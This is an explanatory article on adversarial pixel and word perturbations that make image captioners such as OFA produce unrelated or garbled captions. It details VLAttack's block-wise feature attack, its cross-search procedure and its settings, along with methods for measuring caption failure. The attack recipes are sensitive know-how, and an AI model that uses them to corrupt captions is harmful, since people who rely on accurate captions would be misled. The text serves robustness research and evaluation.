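# Adversarial attacks that make image captions unrelated to the picture or fill them with broken characters

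## Captioning systems, adversarial inputs and the failure observed

Image captioning models, or captioners, describe pictures in sentences. They are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a small, calculated change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, so that the captioner describes something that is not there. In some published cases the caption also contains the Unicode replacement character (�), which software displays where a sequence of bytes does not form a valid character.

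*VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports both failures in one paragraph of an appendix. The researchers altered the pixels of photographs and gave them to OFA, a captioning model from Alibaba. They say the captions in their displayed examples "show no correlation with the input images", and some "may even include replacement Unicode characters", which leave the sentence incomplete. (The paper prints the character's code as `\uffd` instead of the standard `\ufffd`.) In another example, in the body of the paper, OFA described an altered photograph of a horse as a "person".

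The examples shown establish that broken characters occur, but not how often. Authors tend to choose examples that illustrate an attack well, and Yin and colleagues do not report how many captions had broken characters or incomplete sentences. Their captioning results are averages of four scores that compare captions with human ones. CIDEr, a score based on shared word sequences, fell from 145.43 to 2.16, but either fluent sentences about the wrong subject or garbled text could cause a fall that large.

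### How a captioner writes a sentence

A captioner has an encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, and a decoder, which generates the caption from those features one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word, or a sequence of bytes.

*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) used a convolutional network, a standard type of image-recognition network, to compress the picture into a single list of numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a running memory from one word to the next, received that list once, before the first word, then wrote the caption. Parekh (2026) notes in *CaptionFool* that captioners built on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have since displaced this older kind. One Transformer captioner is *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), whose encoder takes in features from many patches of the picture along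 with a fixed instruction, "What does the image describe?" Its decoder draws on the encoder's output at every token. Features that an attacker has corrupted therefore enter only once in the older design but throughout the sentence in the newer one.

In both designs the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step, taking account of the picture and of the tokens already written. The probability of a whole caption S for a picture I is the product of these step probabilities:

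P(S | I) = p(S₁ | I) × p(S₂ | I, S₁) × … × p(Sₙ | I, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The last factor is the probability of a special end token, which stops the loop. If the decoder never produces this token, it continues to a maximum length. Training adjusts the model to give human-written captions a high probability. For convenience, the software adds the logarithms of the factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves.

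*Show and Tell* (Shallue, 2016) announced the release of Google's code for the captioner of the same name. The documentation included a photograph of a surfer and three captions for it, the most likely being "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", with a full stop. The decoder starts with the picture's features and a start token, and chooses "a" as the first word. It then takes that "a" as its next input, computes new probabilities and chooses "man". The loop continues through "surfboard" and the full stop until the decoder chooses the end token, its twelfth choice.

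Shallue lists the probability of this caption as 0.040413. If all twelve factors were equal, each would be about 0.77, so the typical word had a fairly high probability. The other two captions, about a person on "a surf board" and a man on a surfboard "in the ocean", had probabilities of 0.017452 and 0.005743. Together the three account for about 6% of the total, and the rest is spread over an enormous number of sentences that the software did not print. A low probability for a whole caption is therefore normal and is not by itself evidence of an attack.

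A search method chooses the caption's tokens using the decoder's probabilities. Greedy search takes the most likely token at every step, but a good first choice may lead to poor continuations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "man" has probability 0.5 and "surfer" 0.4, and that the best next word has probability 0.4 after "man" and 0.8 after "surfer". Greedy search picks "man" and ends up with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, while "surfer" would have given 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial captions. At each step it extends all of them, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps the best few. The number it keeps is called the beam size.

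A wider beam finds more probable captions, but they are not always better. Vinyals and colleagues first used a beam of 20, which beat greedy search by 2 points on BLEU, another score based on shared word sequences. When they later tried other sizes, they were surprised to get the best captions with a beam of 3. They concluded that the model had overfitted its training data or that probability was a poor match for human judgement. Their figures on copying favour overfitting, since the top caption repeated a training sentence word for word 80% of the time with a beam of 20 and 60% with a beam of 3. A decoder that reuses training sentences this often can plausibly produce a well-formed caption from almost any features, including the wrong ones.

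The loop also carries errors forward. During training the decoder receives the correct previous word, but in use it receives the word it has just produced. Vinyals and colleagues pointed to this mismatch as a weakness of captioners even without an attacker. Under attack, a wrong token early in the sentence becomes part of the input for every token after it.

### Perturbations, budgets and targets

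A perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an input, here the difference between the original and altered pixels. Without a limit on its size, the task would be trivial, since the attacker could swap in another picture. Attacks on captioners keep the change small in two main ways.

A per-pixel budget caps the change at each point. Digital pictures usually store three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Yin and colleagues used a budget of 16/255 for captioning, which lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 16, about 6% of the range, in every pixel at once. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that an attack with half that budget, 8/255, severely lowered all its caption scores for BLIP-2, a newer captioner than OFA.

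A squared-distance penalty works on the total instead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, scaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and looked for the perturbation δ that minimises

c × loss(I + δ) + ‖δ‖²

where the loss is low when the captioner gives the caption the attacker wants, and ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values. The constant c sets the exchange rate between success and visibility. Chen and colleagues began with c = 1, multiplied it by ten until the attack worked, and then searched for a smaller value that still did.

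The two measures are hard to compare without a conversion. Chen and colleagues report an average distance ‖δ‖ of 2.213 when they forced a complete caption. On a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, that corresponds to a typical change of about half a level on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by the full 16 levels on the same picture would give a distance of about 65. But the squared-distance penalty permits a large change at a few pixels, which a per-pixel cap rules out.

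Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular caption. Chen and colleagues got a model to caption a stop sign as "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" and a man on a tennis court as a woman brushing her teeth. They took their target sentences from captions the same model had produced for other pictures, to be sure it could write them. In an untargeted attack, such as the one by Yin and colleagues, any wrong caption will do. Their objective did not specify replacement characters, which were a by-product of pushing the picture's features away from their normal values.

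### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The standard tool is projected gradient descent. The attacker needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing; for a captioner this can be the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct caption. The gradient of the loss indicates, for each pixel value, whether a slight increase would push the loss up or down. The attacker moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has gone over the budget, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

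xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where xₖ is the picture after k steps, α is the step size, ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and Π is the pulling back, or projection. An older method takes one step of the full permitted size and stops. For a targeted attack the direction reverses: the attacker lowers the loss of the chosen caption. Yin and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the caption loss with one that compares the model's internal features before and after the change.

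According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong attack may need a step limit in the thousands to estimate a model's robustness accurately. A captioner that withstands a short attack may therefore still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

Computing a gradient requires access to the model's parameters, so the possible attacks depend on what the attacker knows. With white-box access the attacker knows the whole model, as Chen and colleagues did for their main results. With grey-box access the attacker knows part of it, often a publicly available encoder on which a company has built a private captioner. With black-box access the attacker sees only the captions. The attacker can then submit altered pictures and observe the resulting captions, or compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are accessible, and hope that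 it transfers to the hidden one.

Authors use these labels differently. Yin and colleagues call their setting black-box because the attacker does not know the parameters of the captioner under attack, which its owner has fine-tuned (trained further for the task). But the attacker has the public pre-trained model that the owner started from, and in OFA's case the two models have the same structure. Grey-box describes this setting better, because the attacker has much more information than the outputs alone would give.

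### Three kinds of bad caption

"The caption was wrong" covers several different events, and a test that catches one can miss another. Take the surfer again.

A caption such as "a woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom" can be fluent but unrelated to the picture, and only a comparison with the picture reveals the error. Both of Chen and colleagues' examples above are of this kind.

An ungrammatical caption might break off, repeat itself or lack a verb. An invented example is "a man riding a on a of". A reader can notice the error without seeing the picture. The words may still be relevant to the picture, so an ungrammatical caption isn't necessarily unrelated.

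A caption with invalid characters contains at least one �, as in the invented example "a man riding a w� on a surfboard", so a simple text search can find it. The rest of the caption may or may not be grammatical or fit the picture. Whether a captioner is likely to produce such characters depends on its tokens. Show and Tell picks whole words from a fixed dictionary, so it is unlikely to output an incomplete character, but a captioner whose vocabulary consists of byte sequences can.

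Yin and colleagues combine two kinds of failure when they write that replacement characters result in incomplete sentences. That may be right, but a decoder that is already failing to form a coherent sentence could just as well produce both the stray bytes and the broken grammar. Finding out would require separate counts of the two failures, which their paper does not report.

### Who relies on captions

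Caption failures most clearly affect blind and visually impaired people, who may be unable to check a caption against the picture. Parekh lists assistive technology among the main uses of captioners. For these users, a fluent but unrelated caption is arguably the worst of the three failures because nothing in it suggests an error. A garbled caption also fails to describe the picture, but it looks or sounds faulty.

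Image search and the indexing of social media posts also depend on captions. If the index stores the teddy bear caption for the stop sign, a search for stop signs will miss the photograph and a search for toys will return it. One wrong entry does little harm, but an attacker who can choose captions can control which searches return a picture.

Other software acts on captions that no person reads. Developers use captioners to label training pictures for image generators, and *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack that corrupts the captioner, rather than the pictures, to influence the generator trained on its captions. Perturbed pictures in a training collection could do similar damage, because they would also put wrong captions into the training data.

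## Deciding when a caption is unrelated to its picture

A caption is unrelated to its picture if it fits no better than a caption taken from some other picture. Researchers rarely test for this directly. They usually report how far an average score fell after the attack, and most of these scores were designed to rank captioning systems. A lower score can mean that the captions no longer relate to the pictures, or only that the wording changed. To tell which, a tester has to know what the score measures and what value it takes for unrelated captions.

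### Scores based on shared words

The older scores ignore the picture. They compare the caption with one or more reference captions, normally by human writers, and most of them count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is one of the most common:

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here pₙ is the share of the caption's n-grams that also occur in a reference. *DeepDiary* (2016) explains that a word counts only as many times as it appears in a reference, so a caption that repeats "a" ten times does not raise its score. The brevity penalty, BP, is exp(1 − r/c) when the caption's word count c is less than the reference's word count r, and 1 otherwise.

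The stop sign picture that Chen and colleagues attacked shows how this can mislead. The model's top caption for the clean picture was "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road", which can be used in place of a human reference. After the attack it was "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". Four of the ten words in the new caption also occur in the old one ("a" twice, "on" and "of"), so p₁ is 0.4. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 11/10), or about 0.905, so BLEU-1 is about 0.36. Only one of the nine word pairs matches ("of a"), so BLEU-2 is about 0.905 × √(0.4 × 0.111) = 0.19. No run of three words matches, so BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 are zero unless the software smooths them.

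The teddy bear caption therefore gets more than a third of the maximum BLEU-1 score, even though its content doesn't match the reference at all. An accurate caption in different words can score lower. For example, the invented caption "An octagonal traffic sign beside the street" shares only "sign" and "the" with the reference and is four words shorter, so its BLEU-1 is about 0.16.

Chen and colleagues' averages support this. At their strongest attack setting, BLEU-1 between a second captioner's descriptions of the original and attacked pictures was still 0.339. When two captioners described the same unaltered pictures, BLEU-1 between their captions was only 0.649. For short captions like these, the useful range of BLEU-1 seems to run from about a third to two thirds, rather than from 0 to 1.

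ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both sentences in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the two stop sign captions, this is "a … on … of … a", and the score is about 0.38. METEOR matches single words but also accepts shared stems and synonyms, so "road" can match "street". It penalises matches scattered through the sentence, but its basic form still counts matches on "a" and "of".

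CIDEr deals with this problem by giving more weight to n-grams that are rarer across the reference captions. Words such as "a", "on" and "of" occur in nearly every caption and get almost no weight, so the teddy bear caption should score close to zero. SPICE turns each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relationships and compares the graphs. The graphs for a brown bear on a bed and a red sign by a road should also have nothing in common.

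*Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) tested several metrics on human captions taken from similar pictures and on captions with the words shuffled. CIDEr and SPICE coped well with the borrowed captions but fell behind on sentence structure. BLEU can also miss changes in word order. In *Are metrics measuring what they should?*, González-Chávez, Ruiz and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier analysis in which a single sentence had around 10⁷³ reorderings with exactly the same BLEU score.

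Sentence-embedding similarity compares captions with a language model instead of word counts. The model turns each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. This method handles paraphrase better, but its raw values are hard to interpret. *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning* (2025) reports an average distance of 0.962 between captions of different pictures and 0.729 between human captions of the same picture, so even captions of the same picture were about three quarters as far apart as captions of different ones.

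A targeted attack also allows a much simpler test of whether the caption exactly matches the attacker's sentence. Chen and colleagues reported a 95.8% success rate on this test. The test is strict and would count "A brown teddy bear sitting on top of a bed" as a failure, even though that caption is just as wrong for a stop sign as the target sentence. It also measures the attacker's control over the caption rather than whether the caption fits the picture, and a target sentence chosen at random will sometimes suit the picture.

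### Scores that use the picture

The CLIP score needs no reference caption. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web to give matching pairs similar embeddings and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned it into a caption metric:

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

where c is the embedding of the caption and v that of the picture. The cosines they observed ran from about zero to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches this range to roughly 0 to 1. They chose it for one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, and warn that other versions may have a different range. Some authors report the raw cosine under the same name, so a "CLIP score" of 0.3 could be a good result in one paper and a poor one in another.

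Hessel and colleagues tested how often each of the common metrics scored a correct caption higher than an incorrect one for the same picture. In one test, people wrote both captions. In a harder test, the incorrect caption differed from the correct one by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The table gives their results, with a newer metric from 2026 in the last row.

| Metric | Compares the caption with | Right caption against a wrong one | Right caption against one with a wrong noun |
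|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | references | 90.6% | 66.5% |
| ROUGE-L | references | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| METEOR | references | 97.7% | 78.8% |
| SPICE | references | 96.3% | 75.5% |
| CIDEr | references | 98.1% | 82.5% |
| CLIP score | picture | 99.3% | 87.2% |
| RIGEL | picture | no figure | 98.7% |

The reference-based metrics had five references in the easier test and one in the harder test. Guessing would score 50%.

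Even BLEU-4 usually scores a right caption above a wrong one in tests that supply both. But a tester with a single attacked caption has only one score and must decide whether it is low enough to call the caption unrelated to the picture.

The CLIP score can also stay high despite errors when a caption's most striking words are right. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) shows high scores for captions that correctly mention a zebra or Superman but contain obvious mistakes, such as "cookie" where the picture has a child. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), a collection of captions with deliberate mismatches, the average raw score is still between 0.30 and 0.35. A high CLIP score is therefore good evidence that a caption is related to its picture, but weak evidence that it is correct.

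### People and models as judges

Human raters can tell a degraded caption from an unrelated one, which is the most important distinction here. Vinyals and colleagues asked raters whether a caption had no errors, had minor errors, was somewhat related to the picture, or was unrelated to it. The two middle grades are degraded captions. For a photograph of a man surfing, "a woman riding a wave" has a minor error, "a dog on a beach" is at best somewhat related, and "a woman brushing her teeth" is unrelated.

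Vinyals and colleagues gave each caption to two raters and averaged their scores when they disagreed. Averaging is reasonable for ranking captioners but unhelpful for counting failures. If one rater chooses "unrelated" (1) and the other "minor errors" (3), the average is 2, or "somewhat related", which neither chose. A tester should count the "unrelated" votes and send split decisions to a third rater.

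Raters often disagree about fine differences in caption quality. *RIGEL* (Koyama, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.37 to 0.45 for three sets of such ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People probably agree more often that a caption is unrelated to its picture, for example when it describes a stop sign as a teddy bear.

Language models now do much of the work of evaluating captions, some of them without the picture. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (2025) describes CLAIR, which compares the caption only with reference captions, and FLEUR, which gives the picture to a vision-language model. RIGEL also uses a vision-language model, which Koyama and colleagues trained on human ratings to predict a score from 1 to 5. The methods have been compared on a common set of expert ratings, where 100 would mean the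 same ranking as the experts. RIGEL reaches 59.9 without references, while the CLIP score reaches 51.2, CIDEr 43.9 and BLEU 30.8.

None of these results comes from attacked captions, so a tester should check a judge before relying on it. A judge's scores may depend mostly on how well a caption is written and little on the picture. In *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, a model trained to tell human captions from machine ones also gave high scores to human captions of other pictures, until the researchers added such mismatches to its training. *Flow-CLIP* (2026) describes a simple check for this problem, keeping the captions and swapping the picture. If the same caption still scores best, the scorer is responding to the language. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses further checks that would work equally well for pictures. Its researchers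 spoiled good captions to see whether the scores changed, compared three judges, and asked thirteen listeners to choose between the captions in 100 pairs.

### Finding the chance level

These scores are much easier to interpret when the tester knows how a caption written for a different picture would score. The following procedure works with the CLIP score, a model judge or any other score that separates right captions from wrong ones reasonably well.

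1. Caption the clean pictures and score each caption against its own picture. Set aside pictures that the captioner already describes wrongly, because those errors are not the attacker's work.
2. Shuffle the clean captions so that no picture keeps its own, and score them again. These scores give the chance range. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes such a shuffle for COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, with fixed random seeds so that others can repeat it.
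3. Choose a cut-off before scoring any attacked captions. One reasonable choice is the value that 95% of the shuffled captions fall below. If many clean captions fall below it too, the score does not separate the groups well enough and the tester needs another.
4. Attack the pictures, collect the new captions, and score them against the original pictures. A perturbation that misleads the captioner may also mislead CLIP or a model judge, so the altered picture is a poor yardstick.
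5. Report the share of attacked captions below the cut-off, with an interval, next to the same share for clean captions.

The interval matters because many tests are small. If 43 of 100 attacked captions are unrelated, the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 53%. With 430 of 1,000, it narrows to between 40% and 46%.

The shuffled captions should come from the captioner under test, because human captions differ from its captions in length and style, and that alone could change the score. *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning*, for example, takes its random captions from the model's output for other pictures.

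The chance level depends heavily on how the wrong pictures are chosen. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) measured how often CLIP, given a caption, ranked the picture assigned to it among its top ten out of 5,000. The rate was 68.94% with the original pairs, 33.84% when each picture was given a different but similar caption, and 0.08% with random captions. A chance level based on similar captions would therefore be far too high and would classify many degraded captions as unrelated. Random pairing fits the definition better, although in a collection with many surfing photographs some random captions will fit by luck.

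Word-based scores need a chance level just as much. *Automated Audio Captioning with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports a CIDEr score of 0.526 for a system that describes sounds, 0.026 for the same system given random input, and 0.005 for random words. Few papers on attacks against captioners include such a comparison.

### What a fall in the average can hide

*AICAttack* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) presents a black-box attack that alters selected pixels, and measures its success by how far caption scores fall. The largest BLEU-1 drop in the paper's second version is 0.127, on COCO pictures with an older captioner. Each word in a ten-word caption contributes about 0.1 to BLEU-1, so the average loss is a little more than one matching word. Replacing "street" with "road" could account for most of it. The attack also keeps any change that lowers BLEU, so harmless rewording counts as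 much as a real error.

Li and colleagues also report that semantic similarity, based on word embeddings from the language model BERT, fell by only 0.009. This suggests that most captions kept their meaning but doesn't prove it, because embedding similarities can bunch together near the top of their scale and the paper gives no value for unrelated captions. The average also doesn't show how the damage was distributed. A drop of about 0.127 could mean that every caption lost one word, or that 40% of the captions fell by 0.32 (roughly the difference between a good BLEU-1 score and an unrelated caption's score) while the rest stayed the same.

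*I See Dead People* (Lapid and Sipper, 2023) uses raw CLIP scores, which suit the question better. With the smallest perturbation budget and no target caption, the average score fell from 0.273 to 0.166. This is well below the range in *FINEMATCH*, so the captions probably had more than a few wrong details, although the two papers may not have used the same version of CLIP. Lapid and Sipper did not score pictures paired with the wrong captions, which would have shown whether 0.166 is the chance level. Their "before" scores are for human captions and their "after" scores for machine captions, so some of the fall may not be due to the attack. The "before" average also varies from 0.261 to 0.364 between settings, although the size of the perturbation cannot affect unaltered pictures. With 1,000 pictures per setting, random sampling would explain differences of only a few thousandths.

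An average score is more informative when it falls almost to zero. In the test by Yin and colleagues, the average CIDEr score fell to about 1.5% of its original value. Since no caption can score below zero, at most 3% of the captions can have scored at least half the original average. Nearly all of them must have lost the informative words they shared with the human captions. Some could still have been accurate but worded unusually, so even this drop doesn't show how many captions were unrelated to their pictures.

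### Counting invalid characters separately

None of these scores reliably detects the replacement character. The earlier example "a man riding a w� on a surfboard" shares seven of its eight words with the reference "a man riding a wave on a surfboard", so its BLEU-1 is 0.875, which looks excellent.

Text cleaning can hide the broken character. Before counting words, most metrics split the text into units, and many remove punctuation. If this step also deletes characters it does not recognise, "a wave � on" becomes "a wave on" and every word-based score is the same as for the clean caption. González-Chávez and colleagues note that SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, applies its own splitting, which the user cannot change. BERT's standard tokeniser removes the replacement character, so embedding scores that rely on it cannot detect the fault. SPICE may lose the character when it reduces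 the sentence to objects and relationships. The CLIP score condenses the whole caption into a single embedding, which one stray character may barely change. A model judge might mention the character or ignore it. The tester can check any particular tool by scoring the same caption with and without a �.

The tester should count from the captioner's raw output, before any cleaning, and include both clean and attacked pictures. For each caption, the tester records whether it contains a � and, separately, whether it is unrelated to the picture. A caption made up mostly of broken characters will also fall below the cut-off and so count as unrelated, so the report should state how many captions are in both groups. If no broken characters appear in 1,000 captions, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

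## Perturbing the pixels and the words: the VLAttack procedure

Yin and colleagues designed VLAttack for tasks in which a model receives a picture and some text, such as a question about a photograph. The attacker changes the picture first. If the model still answers correctly, the attacker restores the picture and changes a word of the text. If that fails too, the attacker changes both. In captioning, OFA receives the same instruction with every picture, so the attacker changes only the picture.

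The VLAttack paper dates from 2023, and the models in it (ViLT, CLIP, BLIP, UniTAB and OFA) are from 2021 and 2022. Many current captioners instead attach an image encoder to a large language model, so the paper's results are for an earlier generation of systems.

The attacker looks for an altered picture I′ and an altered text T′ such that

S(I′, T′) ≠ y, with ‖I′ − I‖∞ < σᵢ and cos(U(T′), U(T)) > σₛ

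S is the fine-tuned model under attack and y is the correct answer. ‖I′ − I‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and σᵢ is the limit on that change. U is the Universal Sentence Encoder, a sentence-embedding model, so the last condition keeps the altered text close in meaning to the original.

This definition of success works for questions with short answers but not for captions. A captioner that switches from "a man surfing" to "a man riding a wave" has changed its output without making a mistake. That is probably why Yin and colleagues report a success rate for questions and average scores for captions.

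### Changing the picture

VLAttack alters the picture with the block-wise similarity attack. The attacker cannot compute gradients on S but has F, the public pre-trained model that the owner of S started from. If an altered picture produces very different features in F, it will probably do so in S too.

Both encoders in F consist of blocks, or groups of layers, each of which passes its features to the next. The image encoder processes the picture alone. The Transformer encoder then processes the picture's features together with the text. The attack compares the clean and altered pictures in every block of both:

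L = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(Fαⁱʲ(I), Fαⁱʲ(I′)) + Σₖ Σₜ cos(Fβᵏᵗ(I, T), Fβᵏᵗ(I′, T))

Fαⁱʲ(I) is the j-th feature vector from block i of the image encoder, and Fβᵏᵗ(I, T) is the t-th picture feature from block k of the Transformer encoder. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a cosine of 1 with (6, 8) and 0 with (4, −3). Yin and colleagues chose the cosine because features in a Transformer interact through inner products, which depend on the angle between them.

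L measures the similarity between the altered and clean features, so the attacker has to minimise it by subtracting the gradient step, as in a targeted attack. Adding the step, as in the usual untargeted attack, would raise L and pull the altered features back towards the clean ones. The sign is easy to get wrong because Yin and colleagues call L a loss and describe the attack as maximising distances.

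The attack also needs a random start. If the altered picture starts out identical to the clean one, every cosine is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero and the picture never changes. Yin and colleagues add random noise before the first step, which avoids this problem, although they do not give this as the reason.

The two sums are unweighted, so a block with more feature vectors counts for more. In a convolutional image encoder, the early blocks have finer grids than the later ones. A 60 by 60 grid contributes 3,600 cosines, while a 30 by 30 grid contributes 900. Using averages instead of sums would therefore change the attack somewhat.

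Disturbing every block gives the attacker a better chance that some of the damage carries over to the fine-tuned model. An earlier method, BadEncoder, compares only the encoder's final output, which Yin and colleagues argue is too narrow because fine-tuning changes the final features considerably. In one example with ViLT, the question was about a jacket, and the altered picture moved the model's attention from the jacket to the background.

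L does not depend on the decoder or the caption it produces, so the attacker needs neither a correct caption nor a target caption. This makes the attack easy to move from one task to another, but the attacker cannot control what the wrong caption says.

### Changing a word

For the text, Yin and colleagues used an existing method, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, developed for text classifiers. It first finds the words that matter most to the model's answer. The attacker replaces each word in turn with a blank, or mask, and records how far the score of the correct answer falls:

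importance of word w = score(full text) − score(text with w masked)

In an invented example, a model is asked "What is the man holding?" and gives the answer "surfboard" a score of 8. If the score falls to 7.5 without "man" and to 3 without "holding", the two words have importances of 0.5 and 5, so the attacker starts with "holding".

The language model BERT then proposes replacements that suit the sentence, perhaps "carrying". The attacker leaves the original word in the sentence that BERT processes. Li, Ma and colleagues explain this choice with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attacker hid "cat", BERT could just as easily propose "dog". When BERT splits a rare word into pieces, the attacker combines the proposals for each piece. Three pieces with ten proposals each give 1,000 combinations, and the attacker keeps the most natural ones.

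The attacker tries the replacements one by one and stops when the answer changes. If none succeeds, the original method keeps the replacement that lowers the correct answer's score the most and moves on to the next word. VLAttack allows only one changed word, so the attacker must restore the original text before trying another. In an example from Yin and colleagues, replacing "kid" with "child" had no effect, but replacing "small" with "cute" changed the answer.

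That example also shows a weakness of the method. "Small" and "cute" are not synonyms, so swapping them changes the question, and a different answer is not necessarily an error. The similarity threshold is meant to exclude such changes, but sentence embeddings can miss a difference in a single adjective.

To compute the importance score, the attacker must also see the model's score for its final answer, not just the answer itself. A captioner has no single correct answer, so using BERT-Attack on its prompt would require a substitute score, such as the probability of the caption for the clean picture.

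### Alternating between the two

If neither change works alone, the attacker combines them in what Yin and colleagues call the iterative cross-search attack. By this point the attacker has a partly altered picture and a list of altered texts that met the similarity threshold. The procedure continues as follows:

1. Rank the altered texts by their similarity to the original, with the most similar first.
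2. Divide the remaining picture steps equally among the texts. If there are more texts than steps, keep only as many texts as there are steps.
3. Give the model the current picture with the first text, and stop if the answer is wrong.
4. Otherwise, continue the block-wise attack on the picture with that text as input, and test the pair again.
5. Move to the next text, keeping the changes to the picture, and repeat until the answer changes or the texts run out.

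Yin and colleagues allow 40 steps for altering the picture and use 20 of them before changing any text. Each altered text then gets six of the remaining 20 steps if there are three texts, but only one if there are 20 or more. If no altered text passes the threshold, all 20 are used on the picture, and the whole procedure is the same as a 40-step block-wise attack.

To test whether the alternation helps, Yin and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that stops changing the picture and then tries each altered text with it. The simpler method did better than attacking the picture and text separately but worse than the cross-search, so some of the benefit comes from adapting the picture to the new wording.

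The other settings are:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel value | 16/255 (4/255 for locating objects) |
| Step size | 0.01 |
| Picture steps in total | 40 |
| Picture steps before any text change | 20 |
| Text similarity | above 0.95 |
| Words changed | at most 1 |

A step of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel value can go from its original level to the limit in seven steps. The other 33 of the 40 steps let the attacker reverse changes that don't help. In tests on ViLT, the success rate rose sharply between 10 and 20 steps and was highest at 40.

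ViLT gave wrong answers most often when the attacker spent only 5 steps on the picture before turning to the text. But Yin and colleagues chose 20 steps because switching earlier changes more words, which makes the altered inputs look less natural.

### What happened to OFA's captions

For captioning, Yin and colleagues attacked OFA on COCO pictures. They compared the block-wise attack with three older attacks that also disturb a model's internal features: dispersion reduction (DR), the feature disruptive attack (FDA) and self-supervised perturbation (SSP). Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

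| Pictures | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 145.43 | 42.81 | 31.30 | 25.37 |
| DR | 95.52 | 30.26 | 24.47 | 17.89 |
| FDA | 55.75 | 17.77 | 17.92 | 11.36 |
| SSP | 23.54 | 10.99 | 12.52 | 5.67 |
| Block-wise attack | 2.16 | 3.04 | 8.08 | 1.50 |

DR leaves about two thirds of the clean CIDEr score, SSP about a sixth, and the block-wise attack 1.5%. These attacks all target features rather than the caption, so the choice of which features to disturb matters a great deal.

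METEOR falls to about a quarter of its clean value, while CIDEr and SPICE fall almost to zero. This is the pattern to expect from captions that still contain common words such as "a" and "on" but describe the wrong things.

A rough calculation supports this reading. If 1.5% of the captions had survived intact, which would account for the remaining CIDEr, and the rest had shared nothing with the human captions, BLEU-4 would be about 0.6 and METEOR about 0.5. The actual values are 3.04 and 8.08, so many of the failed captions must still have contained ordinary caption phrases, and complete gibberish was probably not the usual result. But a stray � barely changes these scores, so they don't show how common broken characters were.

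Yin and colleagues took the "clean" scores from the original OFA paper rather than measuring them again. If the two papers used different pictures or search settings, part of the difference in scores does not come from the attack. Such a mismatch could hardly explain a drop from 145 to 2, but it could matter for a weak attack such as DR. Yin and colleagues also do not report scores for pictures with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from the calculated pattern and how much from noise in general.

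In an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method, attacking the features of both encoders lowered BLEU-4 and CIDEr further than attacking either alone. On another task, visual reasoning with ViLT, attacking only the image encoder had little effect. ViLT turns patches of the picture into features with a single linear step, so an attacker can disturb very little in its image encoder.

Newer captioners can fail just as badly. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Its CIDEr score on COCO fell from 126.49 to 20.59 with a budget of 2/255, to 12.35 with 4/255 and to 8.36 with 8/255. These budgets are much smaller than the 16/255 used for OFA, but Malik and colleagues had white-box access and directly lowered the probability of the correct caption,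 so the results don't show whether LLaVA or OFA is more robust.

### Captioning used pixels only

The sentence about replacement characters in the VLAttack appendix is easy to misread because, just before it, Yin and colleagues describe their examples for all six tasks as the result of "adding pixel and word perturbations". A reader could conclude that the attacker also changed the wording of OFA's instruction, and that this change contributed to the broken characters.

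The rest of the paper rules this out. Yin and colleagues write in the main text that they "only perturb image" for captioning and image classification because both use a fixed text prompt. Their overview of the tasks also lists the picture as the only input attacked for captioning. The mention of word perturbations applies to other tasks in the same set of examples, such as question answering.

The unrelated captions and the broken characters therefore both came from changes to pixels. OFA received the same instruction for the clean and altered pictures, so an unusual character or odd phrase in the prompt cannot have caused them. The decoder generated the invalid text from a normal instruction and corrupted picture features.

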